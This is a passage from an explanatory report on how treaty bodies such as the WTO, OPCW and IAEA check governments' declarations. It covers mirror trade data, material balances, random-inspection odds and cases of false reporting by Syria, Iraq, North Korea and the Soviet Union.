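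The first results were poor. The United States filed another counter-notification against China in 2014 and then a third, on emerging industries, according to USTR and the Department of Commerce's *Subsidies Enforcement*. USTR and the Department of Commerce (2016) told Congress that they were still pressing China to notify hundreds of subsidies from the earlier lists. A fourth counter-notification, on fisheries, followed in 2016.

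China then began to report more. The April 2017 agenda in the WTO's *Committee on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2017) includes Chinese supplements to notifications for cycles as far back as 2003. China's 2021 notification covered subsidies by local governments, which the American list had emphasised, and an attachment listed their legal basis. By October 2026 China had filed its 2025 notification. India was also filing, though the committee was still reviewing some of India's overdue notifications from earlier cycles.

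The counter-notifications probably contributed to this, but China was under pressure from several directions, so nobody can isolate their effect. American officials still considered the Chinese notifications incomplete in 2024. Disputes were a faster way to end a subsidy. The United States began one in 2015 over a Chinese programme that paid export subsidies to hundreds of companies, and by April 2016 China had agreed to dismantle the programme (USTR and Department of Commerce, 2017).

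### Draft product and food safety rules

Two other WTO agreements require governments to notify many product standards and food safety rules while they are still drafts, if the rules could significantly affect trade. Other members can then comment before a rule is final, and the committee on technical standards recommends giving them at least 60 days to do so.

The secretariat compiles a monthly list of notices on technical standards, with a column for the comment deadline. The March 2024 list (WTO, 2024) includes an Argentine notice about labelling, quality and safety requirements for ceramic tiles. It was the seventh addendum to the original notice, so foreign tile makers could follow the rule as Argentina revised it. A manufacturer that finds a requirement unworkable can ask its government to comment, and Argentina must take the comment into account but doesn't have to accept it.

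By contrast, a subsidy notification describes subsidies already granted. The standard form covers the most recently completed year, so a notification due in June 2025 normally describes subsidies from 2024. The committee first examined Mexico's in October 2026, nearly two years after that money had been spent. By then, questions can't change the payment, but they can clarify what happened or help prepare a dispute.

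### Trade Policy Reviews

The WTO's secretariat has a larger role in the Trade Policy Review, which examines a member's trade policies as a whole. The secretariat writes its own report on the member's laws, tariffs, subsidies and other measures, and the government under review submits a separate one. All the members then discuss both reports and question the government. The four largest traders have a review every three years, the next 16 every five years and most others every seven.

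The secretariat can use laws, budgets and other public sources as well as what the government tells it, so a government can't keep a published subsidy out of the review by failing to notify it. The secretariat's criticism is also harder to dismiss than a rival's because the secretariat has no industry to protect. In 2024, the United States supported its own complaints by citing the secretariat's conclusions about China's lack of transparency over its subsidies.

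The reviews still depend partly on notifications. Valencia (2024) explains in *WTO members' notification obligations over time* that the body conducting the reviews uses notifications to analyse how subsidies affect trade. The secretariat has no power to inspect a ministry's accounts, so it may miss a loan that appears in no public document. Because reviews are several years apart, a subsidy can also begin and end without appearing in one. When members set up the system, they agreed that the reviews would not serve as a basis for enforcing specific obligations or for disputes.

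### How many members notify

By 30 October 2026, 73 members had filed the full subsidy notifications due in June 2025, and 93 had not. That is a submission rate of 44 per cent, down from 77 per cent for the 1995 cycle, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The rate counts all notifications, including nil notifications, regardless of content, so India's 2011 notification, which covered three programmes, would count as much as a complete one.

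The comparison with 1995 may exaggerate the decline, because governments have had three decades to file late for that cycle. It is fairer to compare cycles at a similar time after their deadlines. Steel Market Update (2016) and World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) give earlier counts of missing notifications that allow this comparison. The WTO had almost the same number of members in 2016 as in 2026.

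| Time since the deadline | Members missing in October 2016 | Members missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 89, for the 2015 cycle | 93, for the 2025 cycle (October) |
| About 3 years | 63, for the 2013 cycle | 78, for the 2023 cycle (April) |
| About 5 years | 57, for the 2011 cycle | 80, for the 2021 cycle (April) |

In 2026, members were only slightly less likely to have filed by the 16-month mark than ten years earlier. The larger change is among members that miss the deadline by years. Many of them used to file eventually, but fewer do now.

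The total also depends on how one counts the European Union. The 166 members include the EU and its 27 countries, and the EU submits notifications for all of them. If all 28 are among the 73, only 45 of the other 138 members have filed, or about a third. *Subsidies and Future PTAs* gives a much lower figure for October 2022, when 38 members had notified subsidies and ten had notified that they had none. It seems to count the EU as one member, which probably explains the difference.

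Compliance looks much better by a second official measure. Members had met 78.7 per cent of their notification requirements across the WTO's agreements on goods by the end of 2025, up from 77.6 per cent a year earlier. The secretariat's report on these rates covers "regular/periodic and one-time only" notifications from 1995 to 2025, according to the agenda of the WTO's Goods Council, which oversees those agreements. A one-time notification might identify the office that handles countervailing duty investigations. It takes little work, and once a member has sent it, that requirement is met.

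A member that owes ten one-time notifications and one on subsidies could file all ten, skip the subsidy notification, and still meet 91 per cent of its requirements. The goods figure can therefore rise while subsidy reporting gets worse. The title of the secretariat's report also suggests that the figure leaves out notices of draft rules, which fall due only when a government drafts one. A rate for those would be hard to calculate, since nobody knows how many drafts governments failed to notify.

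The United States pointed out in May 2026 that some members had gone decades without sending required notifications, and that many of these would be simple "nil" notifications, which state that a member has nothing to report. A nil notification would take an official very little time. The United States also praised Botswana and Côte d'Ivoire for recent progress.

The newest duty to notify comes from the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which entered into force on 15 September 2025. The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Its committee held its first review on 29 October 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). By then 28 members had submitted 78 notifications, and the committee examined 34 of them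 from 20 members.

Those 34 contained descriptions of fisheries regimes and of the measures members had taken to apply the agreement, lists of vessels and operators caught fishing illegally, and information about the regional fisheries organisations that members belong to. This information will help members judge whether a subsidy is lawful. For example, they need to know which vessels have fished illegally before they can object to payments for them. The committee was still considering draft templates for notifications and procedures for reviewing them.

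## How a report is tested against other evidence

The easiest way to check a report is to compare its own figures with each other. Suppose Merrow, the invented company that makes thiodiglycol, began the year with empty tanks and reports that it made 5 tonnes, sold 4 tonnes at home and exported 3. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Similarly, a government that notifies a subsidy of €50 per tonne on a million tonnes of steel can't have spent only €20 million on the subsidy.

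Other contradictions concern what a site does. The OPCW asks each "other chemical production facility" to describe its products with standard codes. Some codes stand for work that nobody normally has to declare, so a site that uses one may not belong in the declaration. In 2024, errors in declarations led inspectors to travel to three sites that did not qualify for inspection, according to the OPCW (2025). But checking for contradictions catches mistakes much better than lies, since anyone who invents production figures can make them add up.

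A secretariat can also compare a report with last year's to find sudden changes. If a country's imports of a chemical rise a thousandfold, someone has probably entered kilograms as tonnes. If a trader that declared every year stops, it may have left the business, or the employee who knew the rules may have left the company. The OPCW suggests that governments routinely send a reminder to every firm that has declared trade before.

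Comparing reports over time can miss misreporting that produces a steady record. A plant that has under-reported by the same amount since its first declaration will have such a record, as will one whose clerk copies last year's figures into this year's form. An unchanged number may therefore need checking too.

### Mirror data

When a chemical crosses a border, two governments should report it. Their reports of the same transaction are known as mirror data. Comparing them takes the least work of any test that can reveal omissions as well as errors, because one government may report a shipment that the other left out.

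The OPCW's secretariat compares the yearly totals that governments declare for each chemical and each trading partner. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy arises when one government declares a quantity above the reporting threshold and the other declares nothing, or when both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. For Schedule 3 chemicals the threshold is 30 tonnes. If the exporter declares 20 tonnes, a declaration of 100 tonnes by the importer triggers a query because the gap is 80 tonnes, but a declaration of 45 tonnes does not because the gap is only 25.

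The secretariat then writes to both governments. Each letter lists only the discrepancies that involve its recipient, so no government sees the rest of its partner's trade. The OPCW's handbook advises officials to check their own records, then customs data, then the companies, before contacting the other government. Some countries' laws forbid officials from sharing a firm's trade figures with a foreign government. A few of these countries instead ask the firm to contact its trading partner, which can then speak to its own government.

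Most of the handbook's advice is about innocent causes, and its worked examples show how a pattern of figures can suggest one.

| What the governments declared | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One exported 40 tonnes of diethyl phosphite; the other imported 40 tonnes of dimethyl phosphite | Someone confused two similar names |
| One exported 60 tonnes; the other imported 60,000 | Someone confused kilograms with tonnes, or a decimal comma with a thousands separator |
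| One exported 60 tonnes in 2010; the other imported 60 tonnes in 2011 | The ship was at sea at New Year |
| Country A imported 60 tonnes from B; country C exported 60 tonnes to A | A named the country that made the chemical or sent the invoice, instead of the one that dispatched it |
| A exported 60 tonnes to B; C imported 60 tonnes from B; B declared neither | A trader moved the chemical through a port or free zone in B |

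Officials also mix up North and South Korea, or enter Switzerland as SWZ, which was the code for Swaziland. A trader and its customer may both declare the same import. Some governments add up the quantities on import licences, although companies often apply for more than they buy. In 2008 the OPCW's members adopted voluntary guidelines on what counts as an import or export, to remove some of these differences.

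Discrepancies remain common despite the guidelines. For 2023, governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, and 807 of these were above the threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807, or 70 per cent, involving 89 states. For 2019 the Stimson Center gives 581 out of 817, or 71 per cent. The handbook instead measures discrepancies as a share of all transfers, including small ones, and puts them at around a third, in a passage that cites figures for 2010. On that measure the rate was 36 per cent in 2019 and 35 per cent in 2023, so it has hardly changed in more than a decade.

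Declarations of Schedule 1 chemical transfers match much more often. The sending and receiving governments both notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiving government reported the other. These shipments are rare and dangerous, and both sides normally notify each one in advance. Officials can therefore match individual shipments instead of yearly totals that may combine dozens of sales. The same system would cost far more for the 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that members traded that year.

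Because clerical errors are so common, a discrepancy by itself is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A shipment diverted in transit would add one more mismatch to hundreds, and a diversion through country B might produce the same free-zone pattern shown in the table if the goods later reached C. Matching figures don't prove much either if both governments relied on the same false paperwork. If a chemical never leaves the country, there is no second report to compare.

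### Material accounting

Inspectors can also check a factory's report by comparing the amounts of material that go in, come out and remain. The IAEA applies this method to uranium and plutonium. It relies on a "physical inventory listing", which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes as an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material in a plant or a defined part of one. Staff must count and measure the material to compile the list. Krawec suggests a similar list of hardware for AI data centres.

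The IAEA then looks for a gap between the records and the stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount the plant should hold is its opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. The closing stock is the amount staff measure after stopping work. If they copied the closing stock from the books instead, the balance would always be zero, even if material were missing.

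In practice it is almost never exactly zero, even when the plant's operator is honest. Scales are slightly inaccurate, a small sample may not represent a whole tank of solution, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Each figure therefore has a measurement error, usually given as a standard deviation, which describes how far a measurement typically falls from the true value. Here is an invented balance for a plant that handles plutonium.

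| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 | 0.4 |
| Receipts | 500 | 1.5 |
| Shipments | 480 | 1.4 |
| Closing stock | 137 | 0.4 |
| Unaccounted for | 3 | 2.1 |

The plant should hold 140 kg, but staff found 137, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. If the four errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel out, and their combined size is the square root of 0.4² + 1.5² + 1.4² + 0.4², or about 2.1 kg. With errors of this size, a plant that had lost no plutonium would still show an apparent loss of 3 kg or more in about 8 per cent of its balances. The result may justify another measurement, but it doesn't show that anyone took plutonium.

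Inspectors must choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. At this plant, an alarm set at 3.5 kg would go off for about 5 per cent of balances even if no plutonium had been removed. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The alarm would go off about 98 per cent of the time if someone removed 8 kg in one period, but only about 24 per cent of the time if they removed 2 kg. A thief might therefore have a better chance of avoiding detection by taking 2 kg in each of four periods. Inspectors can counter this by adding up the balances, because the missing plutonium accumulates while random errors partly cancel.

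The same percentage error can hide more missing material at a larger plant. Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1 per cent. The error is then 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity, so a yearly balance could not reliably reveal the loss of 8 kg. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and instruments that run continuously, and large plants calculate their material balance more than once a year.

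A dishonest operator might also bring the balance to zero by writing false weights on the remaining containers, so inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the operator's. They usually can't measure every container, so they measure a random sample, and their chance of finding a false weight depends on how many they measure.

### The odds of a random inspection

The same calculation applies to containers in a store and to factories in a country. Suppose governments have declared N sites, D of the declarations are false, and inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the false ones is

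1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − D, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites whose declarations are all true. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing every false declaration, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of drawing at least one.

If 5 of 1,000 declared sites have false declarations and inspectors visit 50 sites at random, they have about a 23 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five, and that chance rises slowly as they inspect more sites.

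| False declarations among 1,000 sites | 50 inspections | 130 inspections | 450 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 45% |
| 5 | 23% | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 75% | Over 99% |

To be 95 per cent sure of reaching at least one of the five falsely declared sites, inspectors would have to visit almost half of all the sites. At the lowest level of effort, a state with a single false declaration faces only a 5 per cent chance each year that inspectors will visit that site. But if a state kept up the deception at five sites for five years, and inspectors drew a new sample of 50 each year, the chance of reaching at least one would rise to about 72 per cent. That cumulative risk may matter to a government planning a decade-long programme.

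These odds are also a best case, because they assume that inspectors recognise every false declaration they check. If inspectors recognised only half of them, the 23 per cent chance would fall to about 12 per cent.

In 2024, OPCW inspectors visited 18 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection, but only 3 per cent (137 of 4,441) of the other chemical production facilities. If five of those other facilities had made false declarations and sites were chosen purely at random, inspectors would have a 14 to 15 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. Actual selection is more complicated, since the secretariat gives less weight to some sites it has already inspected.

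Industry inspections suggest that governments' declarations are often incomplete. The OPCW reports that 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 ended with a recommendation that the government provide further information in its declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors did not record an "uncertainty" about compliance in any of the 200.

Inspectors can do better than random selection when other evidence points to a particular site. An unexplained mismatch in trade data or a gap in a material balance may justify sending them to a specific factory instead of one picked at random from 4,441.

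### Sites that nobody declared

Suppose that, besides making the five false declarations, a government has left another factory off the list entirely. The formula doesn't apply to that factory, because inspectors draw only from the 1,000 declared sites. Even if they visited all 1,000 and reached every false declaration, they would still miss the undeclared factory.

Syria shows how much a declaration might leave out. It had declared 26 sites related to chemical weapons, but after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the OPCW received information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Visits in 2025 identified at least two locations that Syria might have had to declare. The other sites may turn out to be irrelevant, but inspecting a random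 sample of the 26 declared sites could not have shown whether they were.

To find such places, inspectors need information from outside the report. Insiders are often the most precise source, since they can name a building and describe what is in it. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had served Assad's government told the OPCW about undeclared items at a location it had not visited. According to the OPCW (2026), the secretariat asked the new authorities to leave the items in place and keep them safe, because some might count as chemical weapons. A visit was too dangerous that year, and inspectors went only after Syria supplied security information in January 2026. The experts came forward after Assad's government had fallen, and inspectors can't count on that happening elsewhere.

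Commercial satellites can photograph a suspected site without the government's permission, and older images may show when a building went up or a fence appeared. But the images can't show what happens under a roof, and a plant that makes a weapon precursor may look like one that makes pesticide.

Open sources such as company announcements, scientific papers and news reports can reveal activity that a government left out of its report. The IAEA collects them in a database called the Open Source Information System. Krawec explains that software searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item with the country, the facility and the stage of nuclear work, and ranks items by likely relevance. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards each item, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Much of this material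 is repetitive, and ten articles based on the same leak count as one piece of evidence.

### The Additional Protocol

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which obliges them to declare all their nuclear material. For decades, inspectors concentrated on whether the declared material was still there. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The protocol gives the agency more information and wider access in countries that choose to adopt it.

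The protocol extends reporting to activities that may involve no nuclear material. A state must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site and its plans for the next ten years. It must also declare factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. This makes a secret programme harder to hide, because the government would have to leave out the suppliers and laboratories as well as the enrichment plant. States must also report exports of specified equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm what the exporter declared, which gives the agency mirror data on equipment.

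The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can normally ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles, which a laboratory can analyze to tell whether someone has enriched uranium nearby, even if the equipment has gone. They may also ask to take these samples at places the state never declared. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, such as letting inspectors take samples at an adjacent location.

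The IAEA cannot search wherever and whenever it wants. It needs some idea of where to look, the state can protect commercial secrets and sensitive areas during a visit, and under the protocol the agency may not check the additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A government with something to hide can also decline to join the protocol.

States can give the IAEA more to compare by reporting more than the rules require. Krawec describes a reporting scheme through which they may send trade data on uranium ore concentrates, shipping routes, or transactions too small for the obligatory reports. They may also report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year.

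### Evaluating a state as a whole

About once a year, the IAEA reviews everything it knows about each country. Krawec divides this information into what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources and information that governments provide about one another. She attributes much of the system's success to comparing the three. A government can control its own report, but it would have much more trouble controlling the inspectors' samples, its suppliers' export records and foreign satellite images as well.

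Analysts also work out how a country could obtain material for a bomb, given the mines, reactors and expertise it has, and look for signs of the steps it would still need to take. Suppose a country declares a uranium mine but no enrichment plant. Another government reports selling the country thousands of parts suitable for centrifuges, a local university publishes papers on rotor design, and a satellite image shows a new underground hall with a large power supply. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, but together they don't fit the declaration. The IAEA can ask the government to explain and then request access to the hall or take samples nearby.

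### What inspectors can conclude

The IAEA words its yearly conclusions according to how much it could check. If a country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the agency normally concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This is mainly a judgement about whether the country's declarations are correct, and leaves open whether it has undeclared material elsewhere.

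If the country also has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA may reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign that anyone diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The conclusion improves the country's reputation, and the IAEA can reduce routine inspections at the country's declared plants.

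Even the broader conclusion rests on finding no evidence of a secret programme, which does not prove that none exists. The confidence it deserves depends on how likely the IAEA was to detect one. Finding nothing after years of sampling, with good trade data and prompt answers, is stronger evidence than finding nothing after a few visits and an annual form, although the agency might report both in the same words.

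Sometimes the IAEA can't determine whether a state has diverted nuclear material. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can act on a finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted. The board made such a finding about North Korea in 1993. A government that refuses access or can't explain a contradiction may therefore face consequences even if nobody knows where the material went.

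## What false and incomplete reports have hidden

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons is one of the best-documented false reports under any arms control treaty. Inspectors questioned it for more than a decade while Bashar al-Assad was in power. Since his fall, they have been able to check it against buildings, documents and witnesses he had kept from them. Other governments have hidden activities in different ways, and some may have filed false reports unknowingly.

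### Syria's 2013 declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to AP (2026).

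Syria was in the middle of a civil war, so ships took the declared chemicals abroad in 2014 for destruction. The secretariat verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Destroying the chemicals deprived Assad's forces of a very large stockpile. But inspectors had confirmed only that the items on Syria's own list were destroyed.

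### Gaps in the declaration

In 2014 the secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether the list was complete. The team questioned Syrian officials, interviewed people who had worked in the weapons programme, studied documents and took samples. It raised 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved by March 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors could not verify.

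Some of the issues began with a specific claim by Syria, such as its declaration that one production facility had never made chemical weapons. In October 2020 the OPCW reported that the team's evidence indicated that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there. Syria also said that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bomb casings to conventional use, but Reuters reported in 2017 that inspectors could not account for them. The team could test both claims without first discovering a secret site, because one concerned a known plant and the other a stated number of bombs.

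Further evidence came from the sarin attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, for which international investigators held the Syrian air force responsible. Syria had either kept some sarin in 2014 or made more since then. Either way, it had broken the treaty, and its account of its weapons was false.

However, the team needed Syria's permission to enter the country. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The two sides then held no formal consultations for more than two and a half years, until October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*. At that briefing, Russia still maintained that Syria had met its obligations. The secretariat had strong grounds for calling the declaration incomplete, but it could not show the Security Council a stockpile of undeclared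 bombs.

### The suspension of Syria's rights

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, produced and stored the chemical weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria also had to declare any chemical weapons it still held and resolve every outstanding issue with its earlier declaration, but it did none of these things.

In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW's Conference and Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. AP describes this as the first such sanction against a member. The suspension had little visible effect on Syria's declaration. Syria resumed talks in 2023 but had not completed any of the three measures when Assad lost power. A government already under heavy sanctions and fighting for survival probably cared little about losing its vote.

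### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad's government collapsed on 8 December 2024, and the next day the secretariat reminded the new authorities in writing that Syria's obligations still applied. Syria had declared 26 locations, and in March 2025 teams began visiting some of the more than 100 other locations that were suspected.

By March 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, including some that Syria had declared, and thought that at least four might belong in a corrected declaration. This rate can't be applied to the remaining sites, because inspectors didn't choose the ones they visited at random and security affected which places they could reach.

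The visits soon produced physical evidence. In August 2025, inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. Later that month, inspectors visited locations near Aleppo, but 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from one that the secretariat already knew about. The Syrian army opened an investigation, but even a cooperative government may lose evidence before anyone can examine it.

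The new authorities had also handed over about 50,000 pages of documents by March 2026. The site visits, documents and interviews with former weapons experts helped establish that the omissions were deliberate. The OPCW's Director-General told members in November 2025 that the former government had continually tried to mislead the secretariat about the size of its programme.

In the same speech, the Director-General said that inspectors expected to find parts of the secret programme at five locations in north-western Syria. They could not go there at once because the new government did not fully control that area, and someone first had to clear mines, secure the roads and arrange medical evacuation. In March 2026 the secretariat's staff left Syria because security in the region was worsening.

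A team returned and, in early May, began visiting high-priority undeclared locations on the northern part of the coast and in central Syria. The OPCW reported that month that the team had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*.

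The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013. So the finds also support earlier conclusions about who carried out the attacks.

Analysis of Syria's declaration had shown years earlier that it was incomplete, and roughly which weapons and activities were in doubt. Other information had helped the secretariat narrow its search to particular places. But inspectors needed access on the ground to find the barrels, bombs and rockets, and they gained it only because the government had changed.

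### The corrected declaration

In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty chemical munitions to its declaration, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the transcript of a Security Council briefing. Syria also declared two storage facilities, in Al Qutayfah and Homs, where it was keeping the newly found materials.

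Inspectors returned in August, checked that the stocks matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were empty, so they posed little immediate danger compared with the 1,300 tonnes declared a decade earlier. But this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions from Syria since 2014, and an earlier government had hidden these weapons from inspectors.

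The members had already restored Syria's rights on 9 July. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain them only after it had completed all the measures demanded in 2020, and in late May the secretariat still reported that it had completed none. But in November 2025 the members had authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made", and stated that this would set no precedent. They were rewarding a new government for its cooperation, even though its declaration was still incomplete. This was probably sensible, since the government that had lied was gone, but the members also gave up one way of pressing its successor to finish the work.

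At the OPCW's conference in November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said that a team had found more suspected chemical weapons equipment in Syria earlier that month, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). She and the Syrian government had agreed to speed up the work. Syria's delegation wanted a joint timetable for completing it and ending the special measures against the country, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

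It isn't clear how anyone will know when the work is complete. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and after his fall Israel bombed chemical weapons sites, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Katoub told Arms Control Today that he did not believe Syria would ever have a completely accurate declaration. The members will eventually have to decide how much doubt to accept.

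### Undeclared sites in Iraq

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme partly by declaring other nuclear work and letting inspectors examine it. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. About twice a year, inspectors checked the enriched uranium fuel for the research reactors at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and each time they found it in place. In buildings at the same complex that inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

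One method used large electromagnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. The United States had used it during the Second World War and later abandoned it as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. Iraq built a plant for this at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second at Al Sharqat, but declared neither. The IAEA had a legal right to request special inspections but had never used it to search for undeclared sites.

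After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear material and facilities, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq's first declarations omitted its enrichment programme. In June, acting on intelligence, inspectors tried to enter a site near Falluja and photographed trucks leaving with parts of the magnets used for enrichment, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In July, Iraq admitted that it had worked on several methods of enrichment.

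Checking the declared fuel more often would not have revealed Tarmiya, and the Additional Protocol was a response to that weakness.

### A false figure from North Korea

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea gave inspectors a figure they could test. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, all in one operation in 1990.

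Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant, and laboratories analysed the dust to work out when the separation had taken place. The method relies on radioactive decay. When a plant separates plutonium from spent fuel, it also removes almost all the americium, another metal. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, then slowly turns into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium itself decays so slowly that its loss hardly matters over a few years, so after *t* years

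americium-241 atoms ÷ plutonium-241 atoms = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The longer ago the separation took place, the more americium a sample contains. For samples taken in 1992, the formula gives these approximate values.

| Year of separation | Age of the plutonium | Americium-241 atoms per 100 plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 5 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 10 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 16 |

If North Korea's account had been true, all the samples should have shown about the same age. Instead, the laboratories found several ages, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the nuclear waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had shown inspectors. If the waste and the plutonium came from different batches of fuel, there had to be more plutonium than inspectors had been shown.

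Dust samples showed that North Korea's statement was false, but the IAEA could not tell from them whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to a few grams or several kilograms, enough for a bomb. To find out, it needed access to two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed, and in February 1993 it requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

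### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped to negotiate the treaty and was one of the three governments that held its official texts, but it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a civilian-looking organisation that also made vaccines and other medical products.

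In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory but could not investigate on the spot. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson and colleagues went there and published their results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They mapped where victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air.

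By then, insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 under a special arrangement with Moscow. They saw equipment that seemed out of place in civilian research, but their hosts had cleaned up the laboratories and offered innocent explanations. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who helped host the visits, later defected and confirmed the deception. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

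The Soviet Union had taken part in the treaty's voluntary exchanges of information since 1987 without disclosing its offensive work. Formal inspections might have exposed the programme sooner, but judging by the 1991 visits, inspectors would have needed to arrive at short notice, take samples and speak to staff willing to talk. Much of the equipment for growing bacteria for weapons can also be used to make vaccines, so a brief tour might not have shown what it was for.

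### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Soviet leaders knew their reports were false, but a government may also send a false report because companies on its territory have deceived it. This may have happened with CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and was once widely used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments report their production of such gases every year, and all had to end CFC production by 2010. They reported that CFC-11 production was close to zero from 2006.

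Scientists can test the worldwide total with a balance much like the one for plutonium. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a fairly steady fraction of the gas each year, so

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the atmosphere

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and loses 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, another 55,000 tonnes must have entered it. Some emissions are expected because old refrigerators and foam still leak, but these leaks should decline as that stock ages.

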